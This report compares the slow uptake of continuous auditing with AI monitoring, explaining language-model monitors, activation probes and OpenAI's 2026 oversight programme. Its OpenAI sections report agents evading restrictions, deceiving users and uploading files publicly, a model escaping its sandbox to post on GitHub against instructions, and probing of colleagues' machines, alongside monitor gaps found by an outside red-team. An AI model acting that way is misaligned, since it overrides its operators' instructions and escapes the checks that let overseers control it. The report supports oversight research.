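# Why automated monitoring tools go undeployed, and what this predicts for AI oversight

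## What continuous auditing and AI monitoring do

In continuous auditing, auditors independent of the business they check use automated tools to check a company's transactions or controls at short intervals or in real time. A control is a safeguard against error or fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment. AI monitoring applies much the same idea to AI systems. An AI monitor is software, often another language model, that checks an AI system's writing, actions or reasoning and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

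Auditors have had tools for continuous auditing since about 1990, yet most companies still test their controls by hand, on samples and at intervals. Companies that develop AI models (labs) and organisations that use those models in their work or products (deployers) now face a similar decision about automatic monitoring. The reasons auditors' tools went unused may help predict what labs and deployers will do.

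### The traditional audit

In a traditional audit, people examine part of the records some time after the event. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets out its sampling standard in *AS 2315*. Under this standard, an auditor tests only some of the items in an account to judge the account as a whole. In the standard's own example, the auditor takes every twentieth item out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 among those 50, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the full set. The auditor then compares the projection with the largest error the accounts could contain without materially misleading readers. Auditors sample because examining everything takes time and costs money, and the harm from an occasional wrong conclusion seldom justifies doing so.

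Timing is the other limit. Internal auditors typically test controls in cycles, perhaps months after the activity, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025).

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's operations on its behalf. External auditors work for an outside firm that gives an opinion on the company's accounts. At listed companies, the audit committee, a group of board members, oversees both (Center for Audit Quality, *Intersecting Roles*, 2015). The two may run very similar tests, but internal auditors lack the independence required of external auditors. The AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, therefore sets conditions under which an external auditor may use internal auditors' work. Using the company's own testing in place of new testing is called reliance.

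### Continuous auditing, continuous monitoring and automated controls

Continuous monitoring is the same kind of checking as continuous auditing, but management does it on its own operations. The software can be identical, but its owner differs, as Koen Klein Tank and Rutger van Hillo of the accounting firm KPMG point out in the journal Compact (2016). The IIA advises internal auditors to do more checking where management does little monitoring. Where management monitors a process thoroughly, it advises them to cut back duplicate checks and test whether management's monitoring is reliable.

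Checks can count as "continuous" even if they run only once a month. The IIA's guide suggests daily tests for duplicate invoices, a payroll check every pay period and a monthly check of company purchase cards.

An automated control is a safeguard that a computer system carries out itself, such as blocking a payment that matches no order. It prevents errors, whereas continuous monitoring usually detects them after they happen. Klein Tank and van Hillo prefer prevention where it is possible, and see monitoring as the next best option for controls that cannot be automated in this way.

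### One duplicate invoice, five steps

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for $8,200 and also mails a paper copy, and two clerks each enter it. Without automation, someone lists all invoices every week and a reviewer looks through the list for duplicates. An automated check has five steps.

1. Data feed. The accounting system passes each new invoice entry to the checking software.
2. Rule or model. The software compares supplier, invoice number, amount and date with earlier entries. A strict rule catches only exact copies. A looser one also catches "4471" entered again as "4471-A", and flags more legitimate pairs along the way.
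3. Alert. The software notifies a named person, and only when it has found a possible duplicate.
4. Human review. That person looks at the documents. If the supplier made two deliveries at the same price, the alert was a false alarm.
5. Action. Someone cancels the second payment or recovers the money, and finds out why the system accepted the entry. The IIA's guide asks for a named owner and a planned date for each repair, followed by further monitoring to see whether the repair worked.

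Klein Tank and van Hillo list ten tasks for the manual version of such a check, from logging on to the accounting system to the final sign-off. After automation, people still do four of them: receiving the alert, analysing it, following it up and signing off. Nearly all the saving comes from automating the gathering and sorting of data, while people still make the judgements. An automated control would go further and block the second entry, and a reviewer would be involved only if a clerk objected.

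### The AT&T system

Continuous auditing in this form goes back to the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS), which AT&T Bell Laboratories built for the company's internal auditors. Bell Labs dates one paper on the system, *Continuous Process Audit System*, to October 1989. Later writers usually cite Vasarhelyi and Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018), which presents CPAS as a way to audit large, paperless, real-time computer systems.

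*The CPAS/CCM Experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes in more detail how the system worked. The developers worried that software probes inside a billing system would slow it down, so they began with copies of the reports that the mainframes already produced for managers. A gateway computer collected these copies at short intervals, such as every ten minutes. Small programs then picked out the chosen figures and stored them in a database on the auditors' workstation.

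The rules came in two layers. Metrics were single measurements, such as the number of bills held back because of a serious error. Analytics were relationships that ought to hold between metrics. Vasarhelyi illustrates them with a fictitious long-distance billing system in which call records arrive on tape. On average, 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, and a call costs $0.71, with a 25% discount for 47% of customers. Each tape should therefore produce about $35,400 in bills. If the bills total far less, some calls were probably lost before billing.

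Alarms had four levels. The lowest reported faults in the auditing system itself, the second went to operating managers, the third called in an auditor for a special audit, and the highest warned senior management of a serious crisis. Auditors would step in only when an exception arose, and tests they had run once a year would run every day.

The developers tested their prototype on two very large financial systems. They also planned a later phase in which probes inside the systems could intervene. Looking back in 1996, Vasarhelyi thought the work "may have been somewhat premature".

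### An AI coding agent, the same five steps

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and change code, largely on its own. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. The remaining tests pass, so anyone who looks only at the test results would think the agent had repaired the program.

The data feed here is the record of the session, which includes the engineer's instructions, the agent's messages, and every command and file change. It may also include the agent's reasoning and internal states. The kind of monitoring possible depends largely on which of these the monitor receives.

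A language-model monitor is a second model instructed to look for certain kinds of behaviour in that record. In this case it could detect the deleted file. If it also receives the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, it may find the intention stated outright. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models often write in their reasoning that they are exploiting flaws in their training or obeying malicious instructions planted in material they read. A monitor with access to this reasoning could therefore catch more than one that sees only actions. This advantage may not last, because future models may reason less openly or without text.

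An activation probe classifies text using a model's activations, the long list of internal values the model computes as it processes each word or word fragment. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of these values at each position, averages the sums and compares the result with a threshold. The weights are learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this family that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper also reports tests of a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones.

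Interpretability is the wider field of research into what a model's internal values represent. Some of its more ambitious methods are meant to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Interpretability-based oversight is any oversight that uses a model's internal states as well as what the model writes or does, and a probe is its simplest tool.

The remaining steps are much the same as for the invoice. An alert goes to the engineer or a safety team, and a reviewer reads the flagged passage. If the reviewer concludes that the test was obsolete and the agent was right to delete it, the alert is a false alarm. Otherwise, someone restores the test, ends the session or narrows the agent's permissions. Some monitors take the first action themselves, as automated controls do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that can pause a session until the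 user has looked at it.

### Who can use which monitor

A lab can use every kind of monitor on its own models, but a deployer's options depend on how it gets the model. Most leading models run on their developers' computers or a cloud provider's, and the deployer sends requests and receives answers. Other models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| What the monitor needs | Lab, own model | Deployer, hosted model | Deployer, open-weight model it runs itself |
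|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full chain of thought | Yes | Usually no; at most a summary | Yes, if the model produces one |
| Activations | Yes | No | Yes |

The access described in the middle column has become more restricted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that they never see the raw chain of thought, and many models return no reasoning text by default. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves to disk, and finding only an encrypted signature. McCanna adds that full access requires an enterprise agreement,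 so some large deployers may have it.

Open-weight models let outside researchers study activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors on the activations of four such models. They also replayed altered versions of each conversation through the same model, and monitors trained on the replays did nearly as well as those trained on the original run. A deployer that runs its own model and keeps only transcripts might therefore recover much of what an activation monitor needs by replaying them.

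### Matching the roles

The IIA divides a company's oversight into three lines, which carry over to AI fairly well. The first line is operational managers, who own the risks. In AI, this is the team that runs the agent, at a lab or at a deployer. The second line is the compliance and risk departments, and a safety or security team that operates the monitor does similar work. The third line is internal audit. Its AI counterpart would be a group inside the organisation that reports to the board and neither builds nor runs the agents. An outside evaluator corresponds to the external auditor, and it practises reliance when it accepts the lab's own monitoring results instead of running new tests.

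By these definitions, Google's probes and OpenAI's monitor count as continuous monitoring, because each company is checking its own systems. Continuous auditing of AI would have to be done by someone independent of the teams under review.

The similarity between continuous auditing and AI monitoring is weakest for deployers. A company normally holds the records of its own payments, but a deployer using a hosted model is responsible for its agent's actions while the lab holds the reasoning and internal states that might explain them.

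### Degrees of adoption

A company that says it "uses" continuous auditing may be running anything from a trial to a system that stops payments, so this report distinguishes five degrees of use.

| Degree | Auditing | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Staff test samples by hand, and nobody intends to automate | Nobody checks agent sessions automatically or intends to |
| Pilot | Auditors try the software on one or two systems alongside the old tests | A team tries a monitor on selected sessions |
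| Partial use | The software routinely checks some processes, such as payments but not payroll | The monitor routinely checks some agents, products or kinds of harm |
| Full use | The software checks every transaction in all the processes that matter | The monitor checks every session of all the agents that matter |
| Use that changes decisions | Alerts stop payments, redirect audits or lead to repairs | Alerts pause agents, narrow permissions or delay releases |

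The first four differ in coverage, the share of activity monitored. The last depends on what people do with the alerts, so a company can reach it with partial coverage, and full coverage doesn't guarantee it. CPAS was a pilot. Google's probes for cyberattack requests are at least in partial use, since they run in versions of Gemini open to the public.

### Why an installed tool may not work as oversight

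A tool can keep running while failing at any of the five steps, and complete data does not guarantee that it works. *AS 2315*, in the wording that applies until 15 December 2026, states that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a serious error. For example, asking customers to confirm recorded debts will not reveal debts that nobody recorded. Similarly, a monitor that covers every session on the company's own platform will miss an agent that an engineer runs through a private account.

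The rule may also be wrong, or right only for the cases its makers considered. Vasarhelyi conceded that there was "very little validation of the rules" built into CPAS. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which real users also send. Even a high test score does not prove that a monitor works. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a detector that scored 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but may not have recognised malicious content. It also cites a critic model that scored 0.94 but could make an agent less successful when its warnings led to intervention.

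People also have to review what the software flags, and the IIA expects a high volume of flagged transactions when a company first switches it on. If nobody has the time to review them, or the authority to stop a payment or a session, the alerts pile up in a log, but the company can still accurately report that it monitors all its transactions.

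## How widely continuous auditing and automated controls are used

Surveys since 2006 have found that between a fifth and a half of companies use some form of continuous auditing, with no steady rise from one survey to the next. Early surveys mostly measured whether a company had any continuous auditing. Later ones mostly measured what share of a company's controls over financial reporting were automated. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX 404) requires listed companies to assess these controls. A company can have automated controls without continuous auditing. For example, its software might block every payment that matches no order, while its auditors still test that block by hand once a year.

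### The surveys of 2006 to 2011

In the *PricewaterhouseCoopers 2006 State of the Internal Audit Profession Study*, which drew on 444 audit managers, half of the companies surveyed had continuous auditing, up from 35% a year earlier. Two other large accounting firms, KPMG and Grant Thornton, published surveys in 2010 and 2011. In *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation*, Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta (2012) compare all three with their own May 2011 survey of members of the Institute of Management Accountants.

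| Survey | Fully operational in at least one system | In place but not fully developed | Planned | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2006 | 13% | 37% | 31% | 19% |
| KPMG, 2010 | 7% | 13% | 3% | 77% |
| Grant Thornton, 2011 | 33% (both columns together) | | 67% (both columns together) | |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011 | 21% | 22% | 16% | 40% |

Full and partial use together come to 50%, 20%, 33% and 43%. Most of this variation probably comes from differences in who answered and how each survey firm worded the question, since companies are unlikely to have installed the software by 2006, scrapped it by 2010 and reinstalled it a year later. Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that use had grown little, if at all, and that companies were mostly still experimenting and running pilots.

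Some companies in the first column may also have had only partial use, because one fully working system was enough to qualify.

For the 2011 survey, the institute emailed 9,013 members and received 210 usable answers, a response rate of 2.3%. A companion survey on continuous monitoring had a similar response rate, with 405 answers from 17,255 emails. The email asked recipients to answer only if they knew about their company's actual or planned adoption, and otherwise to forward it to a colleague who did. People at companies with no adoption or plans to report had little reason to do either, so the 43% figure is probably too high.

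### What companies counted as continuous

PwC conceded in 2006 that many of the programmes it had counted in these figures were manual and "not necessarily 'continuous.'" *PwC Publishes 2007 Internal Audit Survey* (Oringel, 2007) reports that 41% of companies described their programmes as entirely manual in 2006, and 11% did in 2007. The share with a fully implemented programme fell from 13% to 11% over the same period. Oringel, whose business was continuous auditing, thought companies might have learned what a real programme involves. Oringel wrote that an auditor could meet a textbook definition by revising the audit plan twice a year instead of once, whereas a real programme would examine transactions nearly weekly or even daily.

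Gonzalez and colleagues found that 13.2% of users in 2011 ran continuous auditing in real time, and about as many ran it by the minute, hourly or daily. Some 61% ran it monthly or quarterly. A quarterly check is hard to tell apart from the periodic testing that continuous auditing was supposed to replace. The base for these percentages is unclear. The percentages correspond to 98 companies with full systems and 38 with partial ones, but 21% and 22% of 210 respondents would be about 45 companies in each group.

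Vasarhelyi, who wrote the early papers on AT&T's system, and three co-authors interviewed 22 managers and 16 staff at nine leading internal audit departments for a 2012 study. Several departments had begun some form of continuous auditing or control monitoring. But on the researchers' maturity scale, all nine fell between the traditional audit and an "emerging" stage, and none had reached the continuous stage. Nine departments are too few to estimate how common continuous auditing is, but these had a reputation for being ahead, so ordinary departments were probably further behind.

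Eulerich, Georgi and Schmidt later surveyed heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland for *Continuous Auditing and Risk-Based Audit Planning*, and got a much higher response rate, 17%. They asked how strongly respondents used information from continuous auditing when deciding what to audit. The average among 264 respondents was 2.35 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly). Eulerich and colleagues acknowledge that the profession has no common definition of continuous auditing, and they left respondents to apply their own.

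### Always two years away

Survey respondents have repeatedly expected their companies to adopt continuous auditing soon. According to Compliance Week, 81% of the companies in PwC's 2006 survey either had continuous auditing or planned to develop it. Gonzalez and colleagues noticed that respondents in the earlier surveys expected their companies to be considerably further along in two years, whatever their current state. In their own survey, among respondents without a system who gave a date for adopting one, about 80% chose a date within 24 months.

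The pattern continued after 2011:

- Insurance Journal (2012) reported on a survey by Protiviti, a consulting firm, in which only 17% of respondents had no plans to automate their controls further.
- Compact's *Continuous Auditing & Continuous Monitoring (CA/CM)* described a survey of 718 people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, published in 2013. Respondents expected the share of organisations investing nothing in either practice to fall from 37% to 19% within two years.
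- Protiviti's *SOX Compliance and the Promise of Technology and Automation* (2021) asked companies that used no technology tools in SOX 404 testing about their plans. Among the more digitally advanced, 37% meant to start in the next fiscal year and another 50% within two years. Among the rest, the figures were 22% and 47%.
- In Protiviti's *The Evolution of SOX* (2023), only 5% of respondents had no plans to automate further.

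None of these surveys followed the same companies over time, so nobody knows how many plans were never carried out. Still, if most of the plans had succeeded, automated testing would be close to universal by now. A lab's or deployer's stated plan to monitor its agents within a year or two deserves similar skepticism until someone checks whether it was carried out.

### Automated controls since 2016

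KPMG's *The 2025 SOX survey* (2025) covers 146 participants, mostly from large US listed companies. The average number of computer systems in scope for their SOX 404 work rose from 17 in fiscal 2022 to 40 in fiscal 2024, while the automated share of controls fell from 21% to 17%.

The automated share probably fell because companies added other kinds of controls, not because they switched automated ones off. The average number of key controls, the ones a company relies on most to prevent serious errors in its accounts, rose from 463 to 546. Applying the percentages to those totals gives about 97 automated controls in 2022 and 93 in 2024, though this estimate is rough because the percentages refer to all controls in scope. Most of the additions were what KPMG calls IT-dependent manual controls, in which a person does the checking using a computer-generated report. Their share rose from 28%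 to 38%. Companies are therefore using more software in their controls, but people still carry out most of them.

Some of the change also comes from different companies answering. Only 69 companies reported their number of systems for fiscal 2022, against 139 for fiscal 2024. KPMG (2023) put the automated share at 37% for companies with revenue above $20 billion, but two years later the figure for companies above $25 billion was 19%. Large companies rarely remove half their automated controls in two years, and both groups were small. The growth in systems is easier to believe, because 62% of the 2025 participants said their own count had risen in the past year.

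The share of respondents dissatisfied with SOX technology rose from 9% to 19% in the 2025 survey, a real change if the samples are comparable. The satisfied share fell much more, from 92% to 58%, but those two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2025 question added a neutral answer, which 23% chose.

The KPMG figures changed little over a longer period. In the 2016 survey, KPMG staff answered on behalf of 59 clients and put automated controls at 18% of the total. PwC's *How the digital-savvy would modernize compliance* gives an average of 15%.

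Protiviti's numbers are higher and vary much more from year to year. The average share of key controls that were automated was 33% in its 2021 survey and 50% in 2022 (Protiviti, 2022), then fell to 30% in 2023. Companies cannot plausibly have automated a sixth of their key controls in one year and undone the work in the next. The Journal of Accountancy's *Addressing continued rise in Sarbanes-Oxley Act compliance costs* (2022) interpreted the jump to 50% as a sign of increasing automation, which was reasonable at the time. It also reports that half of the 562 respondents were chief financial officers, who may know less about individual controls than the people who test them.

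The ranking by company type also changed. In 2021, Protiviti found the highest automated share, 50%, among emerging growth companies (a category of newer and smaller listed companies) and the lowest, 27%, in the class with the largest companies. In 2023, the class with the largest companies was ahead with 33%, and the class with the smallest had 26%. These estimates are too noisy to show a trend.

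Banks also appear to automate few of their controls, despite their large volumes of similar transactions and close supervision. RMA, a banking association now part of ProSight, surveyed 26 financial institutions for its *Testing and Monitoring Industry Survey 2025* (2025). Of these, 69% had automated less than 20% of their controls and another 27% did not know their share, so at most one institution reported a share of 20% or more. In addition, 73% used no automation to test their controls. The sample is tiny and the controls extend beyond financial reporting, but an institution that does not know how many of its controls are automated is unlikely to be monitoring them continuously.

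| Survey | Automated share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2016 | 18% of all controls | KPMG staff, about 59 clients |
| KPMG, fiscal 2022 | 21% of controls in scope | 153 respondents |
| Journal of Accountancy on Protiviti, 2022 | 50% of key controls | 562 respondents |
| Protiviti, 2023 | 30% of key controls | 564 respondents |
| KPMG, fiscal 2024 | 17% of controls in scope | 118 respondents |
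| RMA, 2025 | Under 20% at most institutions | 26 financial institutions |

Survey results depend just as much on wording when the questions are directly about continuous monitoring. In 2023, 36% of Protiviti's respondents used continuous monitoring somewhere in their SOX programme, and 25% used continuous auditing. When KPMG asked in 2025 how companies spread their testing over the year, 1% said they tested samples by continuous monitoring and nearly two-thirds said they tested in two phases. Both results can be right, because a company that monitors duplicate payments and tests everything else twice a year would answer yes to the first question and "two phases" to the second.

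Accounting and consulting firms ran most of these surveys, and they sell help with automation, so they have a reason to report that adoption is low and about to rise. They have no equally clear reason to understate how many clients had already succeeded, and the independent surveys also found limited use.

### The reasons companies gave

Gonzalez and colleagues asked respondents at companies without continuous auditing why they had none. They could choose several answers:

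| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| We have not looked into it yet | 76% |
| We lack the expertise | 20% |
| We do not have the funds | 17% |
| We lack the technology | 15% |
| It would not benefit us much | 8% |
| Other | 11% |

Someone who has not looked into a tool has no basis for judging its benefits, so the 8% figure does not mean that the other 92% thought the tool worthwhile. The recession had little effect, since 87% said that recent economic events had not affected their plans at all.

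Later surveys got different answers, in part because they offered different choices. Among the 718 respondents in Compact, the most commonly named barrier was limited insight into the tools on the market, at 69%. In 2023, 47% of Protiviti's respondents said that many of their controls were not suited to automation, 39% lacked time to explore it, and 31% lacked funding or executive support. Protiviti accepts that some controls require too much judgement to automate, but warns that companies can conclude this too hastily.

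Companies that had automated fewer of their controls were more likely to report a lack of funding or executive support (33%, against 23% of companies with mostly automated controls) and a lack of skilled people (34% against 22%). They were less likely to report a lack of time, which 37% of them mentioned, compared with half of the companies with mostly automated controls.

### What predicted the intention to adopt

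People's stated reasons are not always the ones that move them, so the 2011 survey also tested a model. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology explains the uptake of a new tool by four perceptions:

- Effort expectancy: how far the tool will make the work easier.
- Performance expectancy: how far it will improve results, for instance through more effective audits.
- Facilitating conditions: whether the organisation has the resources and infrastructure to support it.
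- Social influence: how far people inside or outside the organisation press for it.

In *The antecedents of the use of continuous auditing* (2012), Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta asked respondents to rate statements about each factor, then estimated how well the ratings predicted an intention to use continuous auditing. The model accounted for 44.3% of the variation in intention. Effort expectancy and social influence were significant predictors, meaning that auditors were more inclined to adopt a tool that would save them work or that others wanted them to use. The prospect of better audits (performance expectancy) counted for less, and its effect depended on the size of the company's sales.

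In North America, auditors had a stronger intention to use continuous auditing if their peers and superiors encouraged it, while in the Middle East they were more likely to use it if their superiors required it. The motive was different for continuous monitoring, which management runs. Gonzalez and colleagues found that organisations planning to adopt it expected it to help them reach their goals. Managers may benefit more than auditors from catching errors in the managers' own operations.

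These results concern intentions, which had poorly predicted adoption over the preceding twenty years. Respondents also reported both their perceptions and their intentions in a single sitting, so anyone who favoured the technology would tend to score high on both.

### Inattention or weak incentives

Publicity, training and demonstrations should spread continuous auditing if companies lack it because they have never looked into it, but will achieve little if companies have never looked because nobody would reward them for doing so. Anyone hoping to spread AI monitoring faces the same choice between informing companies and changing what they are rewarded for.

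The 76% is the best evidence that inattention was a cause, and it may well have been in 2011, especially among general accountants at companies that had never encountered a continuous auditing system. Later evidence suggests that inattention is not the main obstacle. Among the respondents in Compact, about 90% recognised the main benefits of both practices and 83% had at least considered them, yet only 9% had embedded both across their organisations. If inattention were the main obstacle, a group this well informed should have adopted both far more widely. However, these were different people from the 2011 respondents, and many worked in internal audit.

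Compact attributes the gap to the difficulty of quantifying benefits well enough to justify the expense, especially when the costs come first. It also describes a company that found its justification after a scandal. Prosecutors had investigated the company for paying an estimated €14 million in bribes and blamed the lack of an effective system for detecting them. The company paid a €150 million fine, then built continuous monitoring of its whole purchasing process, with 40 controls, and extended it to sites in several countries, including Germany, China and the United States. The software had been available before the scandal, but going without it had since become expensive. This is a single case, told by people with an interest in such projects, but it shows how quickly a company can find the time and money for monitoring.

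Most companies face no such pressure. PwC attributes slow progress partly to business leaders who see compliance as an obligation with little strategic value and invest accordingly. In KPMG's 2025 survey, companies spent 39% of their SOX hours testing whether controls worked and 5% on improvements such as automation, and 90% could not say how much, if anything, they saved in audit fees because their external auditor relied on that testing. About a quarter of the companies without audit management software told Protiviti in 2021 that their manual process worked well enough or that they struggled to see a return. A manager in that position has little reason to look into continuous auditing and could truthfully say they had not done so.

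Eulerich and colleagues offer mixed support for the idea that auditors adopt continuous auditing when someone important will notice. Heads of internal audit used it more where the audit committee mattered more to their work and where they collaborated more closely with the external auditor. But listed companies and larger companies, which face the most outside scrutiny, used it less. Scrutiny may therefore help only when the people applying it want the kind of evidence that continuous auditing produces.

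Inattention looks more like a sign of weak incentives than a separate cause. Stronger incentives would not remove every obstacle, though, because a company with every reason to monitor its transactions may still be unable to get usable data out of its systems. *Driving and Inhibiting Factors for Implementing Audit Analytics* (Ramadhan, Janssen and van der Voort, 2023) reviews 42 articles on data-driven internal auditing, which includes continuous auditing, and identifies 12 factors that encourage it and 23 that hold it back. The factors range from regulation and investment to data and the auditors' own practices, and many are intertwined.

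## How widely labs and deployers monitor AI systems

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. Few of the companies surveyed about continuous auditing could have reported anything similar, even after thirty years. But the figure covered one kind of activity at one lab, and over the next few months OpenAI had serious problems with other kinds of activity. After each problem, it extended its monitoring, first to long-running agents, then to training and testing, and then to customers.

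### OpenAI's coding agents

In March, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking as the monitor because it wanted its most powerful models to do this work. In standard internal set-ups, the monitor received the whole session: the instructions, the agent's messages, its chain of thought, and every tool call and result. Human reviewers read only the sessions the monitor flagged, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, and the more serious cases reached them within 30 minutes. The unmonitored 0.1% came mostly from custom or local set-ups.

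By the degrees of use described earlier, this was close to full use for coding agents. The monitor reviewed actions after the agents had taken them. The newsletter AINews reported that OpenAI planned to move towards blocking high-risk actions before they happened.

The monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions by then. The most common problems were agents getting around restrictions, deceiving users or hiding their uncertainty. Each affected less than 1% of traffic, but half a percent of 20 million sessions, for example, would be 100,000. Some agents tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions apparently meant to manipulate the sender.

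OpenAI interpreted this behavior as its models being too eager to finish the task. It had found no sabotage, scheming (pursuing hidden goals) or sandbagging (deliberately performing below ability) in real use. The monitor also caught every case that employees reported on their own, and others they missed. This is a fairly weak test, because employees report what they happen to notice, so a monitor could pass it while missing anything well hidden.

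At least one alert led OpenAI to rewrite its standing instructions to an agent. The agent had tried to get around a restriction before eventually complying, and OpenAI concluded that the wording of the instructions had encouraged the attempt. Similar incidents became less frequent afterward but did not stop.

An auditor would probably ask whether the monitoring was independent, because OpenAI was using one of its models to check agents that might run on the same model. A model that had learned to hide misconduct might also overlook it in a copy of itself. OpenAI acknowledged this risk and ran several monitors over each session, including older models. That makes the monitors less alike, but OpenAI still builds and runs all of them.

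### The pause of a long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

In one incident, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted the results.

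OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it. Even a fast human response to an alert would have come too late to keep other contestants from seeing the post.

Other incidents showed that checking one action at a time is not always enough, because each step in a long session could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. In response, OpenAI built the session-pausing monitor mentioned earlier, which follows the whole session as it develops. It also wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

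Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some belonging to other employees. A stricter reviewer might have rated these cases as more severe. The replays were also an imperfect test, because a model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

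OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published this account, and it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

### Training runs and tests

The next extension followed an incident in which OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI calls it the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests indicated that the safeguards already in place on its products would probably have prevented it. If so, OpenAI already had adequate tools but was not using them where the agents were running.

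OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the gap arose. The company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work: internal use of its leading models and their reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. It had not extended monitoring to every training run or other model use that involved tools.

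In the new system, activation probes check every word or word fragment the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If a critical security boundary is at stake, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

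An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a problem, which is as long as the July model took to escape its sandbox. The default is still strict, because the activity stops unless someone shows that it is harmless. Most of the auditing systems described earlier let a transaction stand until someone shows that it is wrong.

OpenAI required this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly to expand the monitoring, and delayed its largest planned run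 until 28 August.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside review published in October, found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July, including reinforcement learning runs that it did not monitor. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but that they had not checked this.

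The review appears to conflict with OpenAI's August account, which lists reinforcement learning runs among the activities the company had been monitoring most closely. Both may be accurate, since the reviewers examined one system and OpenAI may have monitored training with another. A lab's statement that it monitors an activity means little unless the lab also names the monitor and says what share of the activity it covers.

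Later that month, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the current process, which starts with activation probes, followed by a language-model reviewer, two more stages of automated investigation, and a human response. OpenAI now says it monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The August rule extended to less capable models, but only where they used tools.

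| Activity at OpenAI | Stated coverage | What can follow an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents (March 2026) | 99.9% of traffic | Human review, within 30 minutes for serious cases |
| Long-running model (July) | Whole sessions, in limited internal use | The monitor pauses the session and the user decides |
| Training and tests with tools (August) | All, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol | Staff pause the activity unless they can rule out a problem |
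| Astra using tools (August) | All | The same |
| Customers' use of Astra-class models (September) | No percentage given | The monitor pauses or stops the task |

The activation probes are the most surprising part of this arrangement, because they mean OpenAI now routinely uses interpretability-based oversight as the first stage of a larger system. Relying on probes alone would require much stronger evidence that they work. A probe used as a first filter only has to pass enough of the right cases to the next stage, although the cases it misses may never reach that stage.

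### Monitoring of customers' agents

Labs monitor customer traffic for misuse, when a person asks a model for help with something harmful, and for misalignment, when the model itself acts against the wishes of its user or developer. The Google DeepMind probes described earlier are meant to detect misuse. A lab can monitor extensively for misuse without having any system to catch an agent that exceeds its instructions.

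OpenAI announced in September that it would monitor customers' use of Astra-class models for misalignment as well. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. When a company uses the model through its own software, the task stops without that option. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to security.

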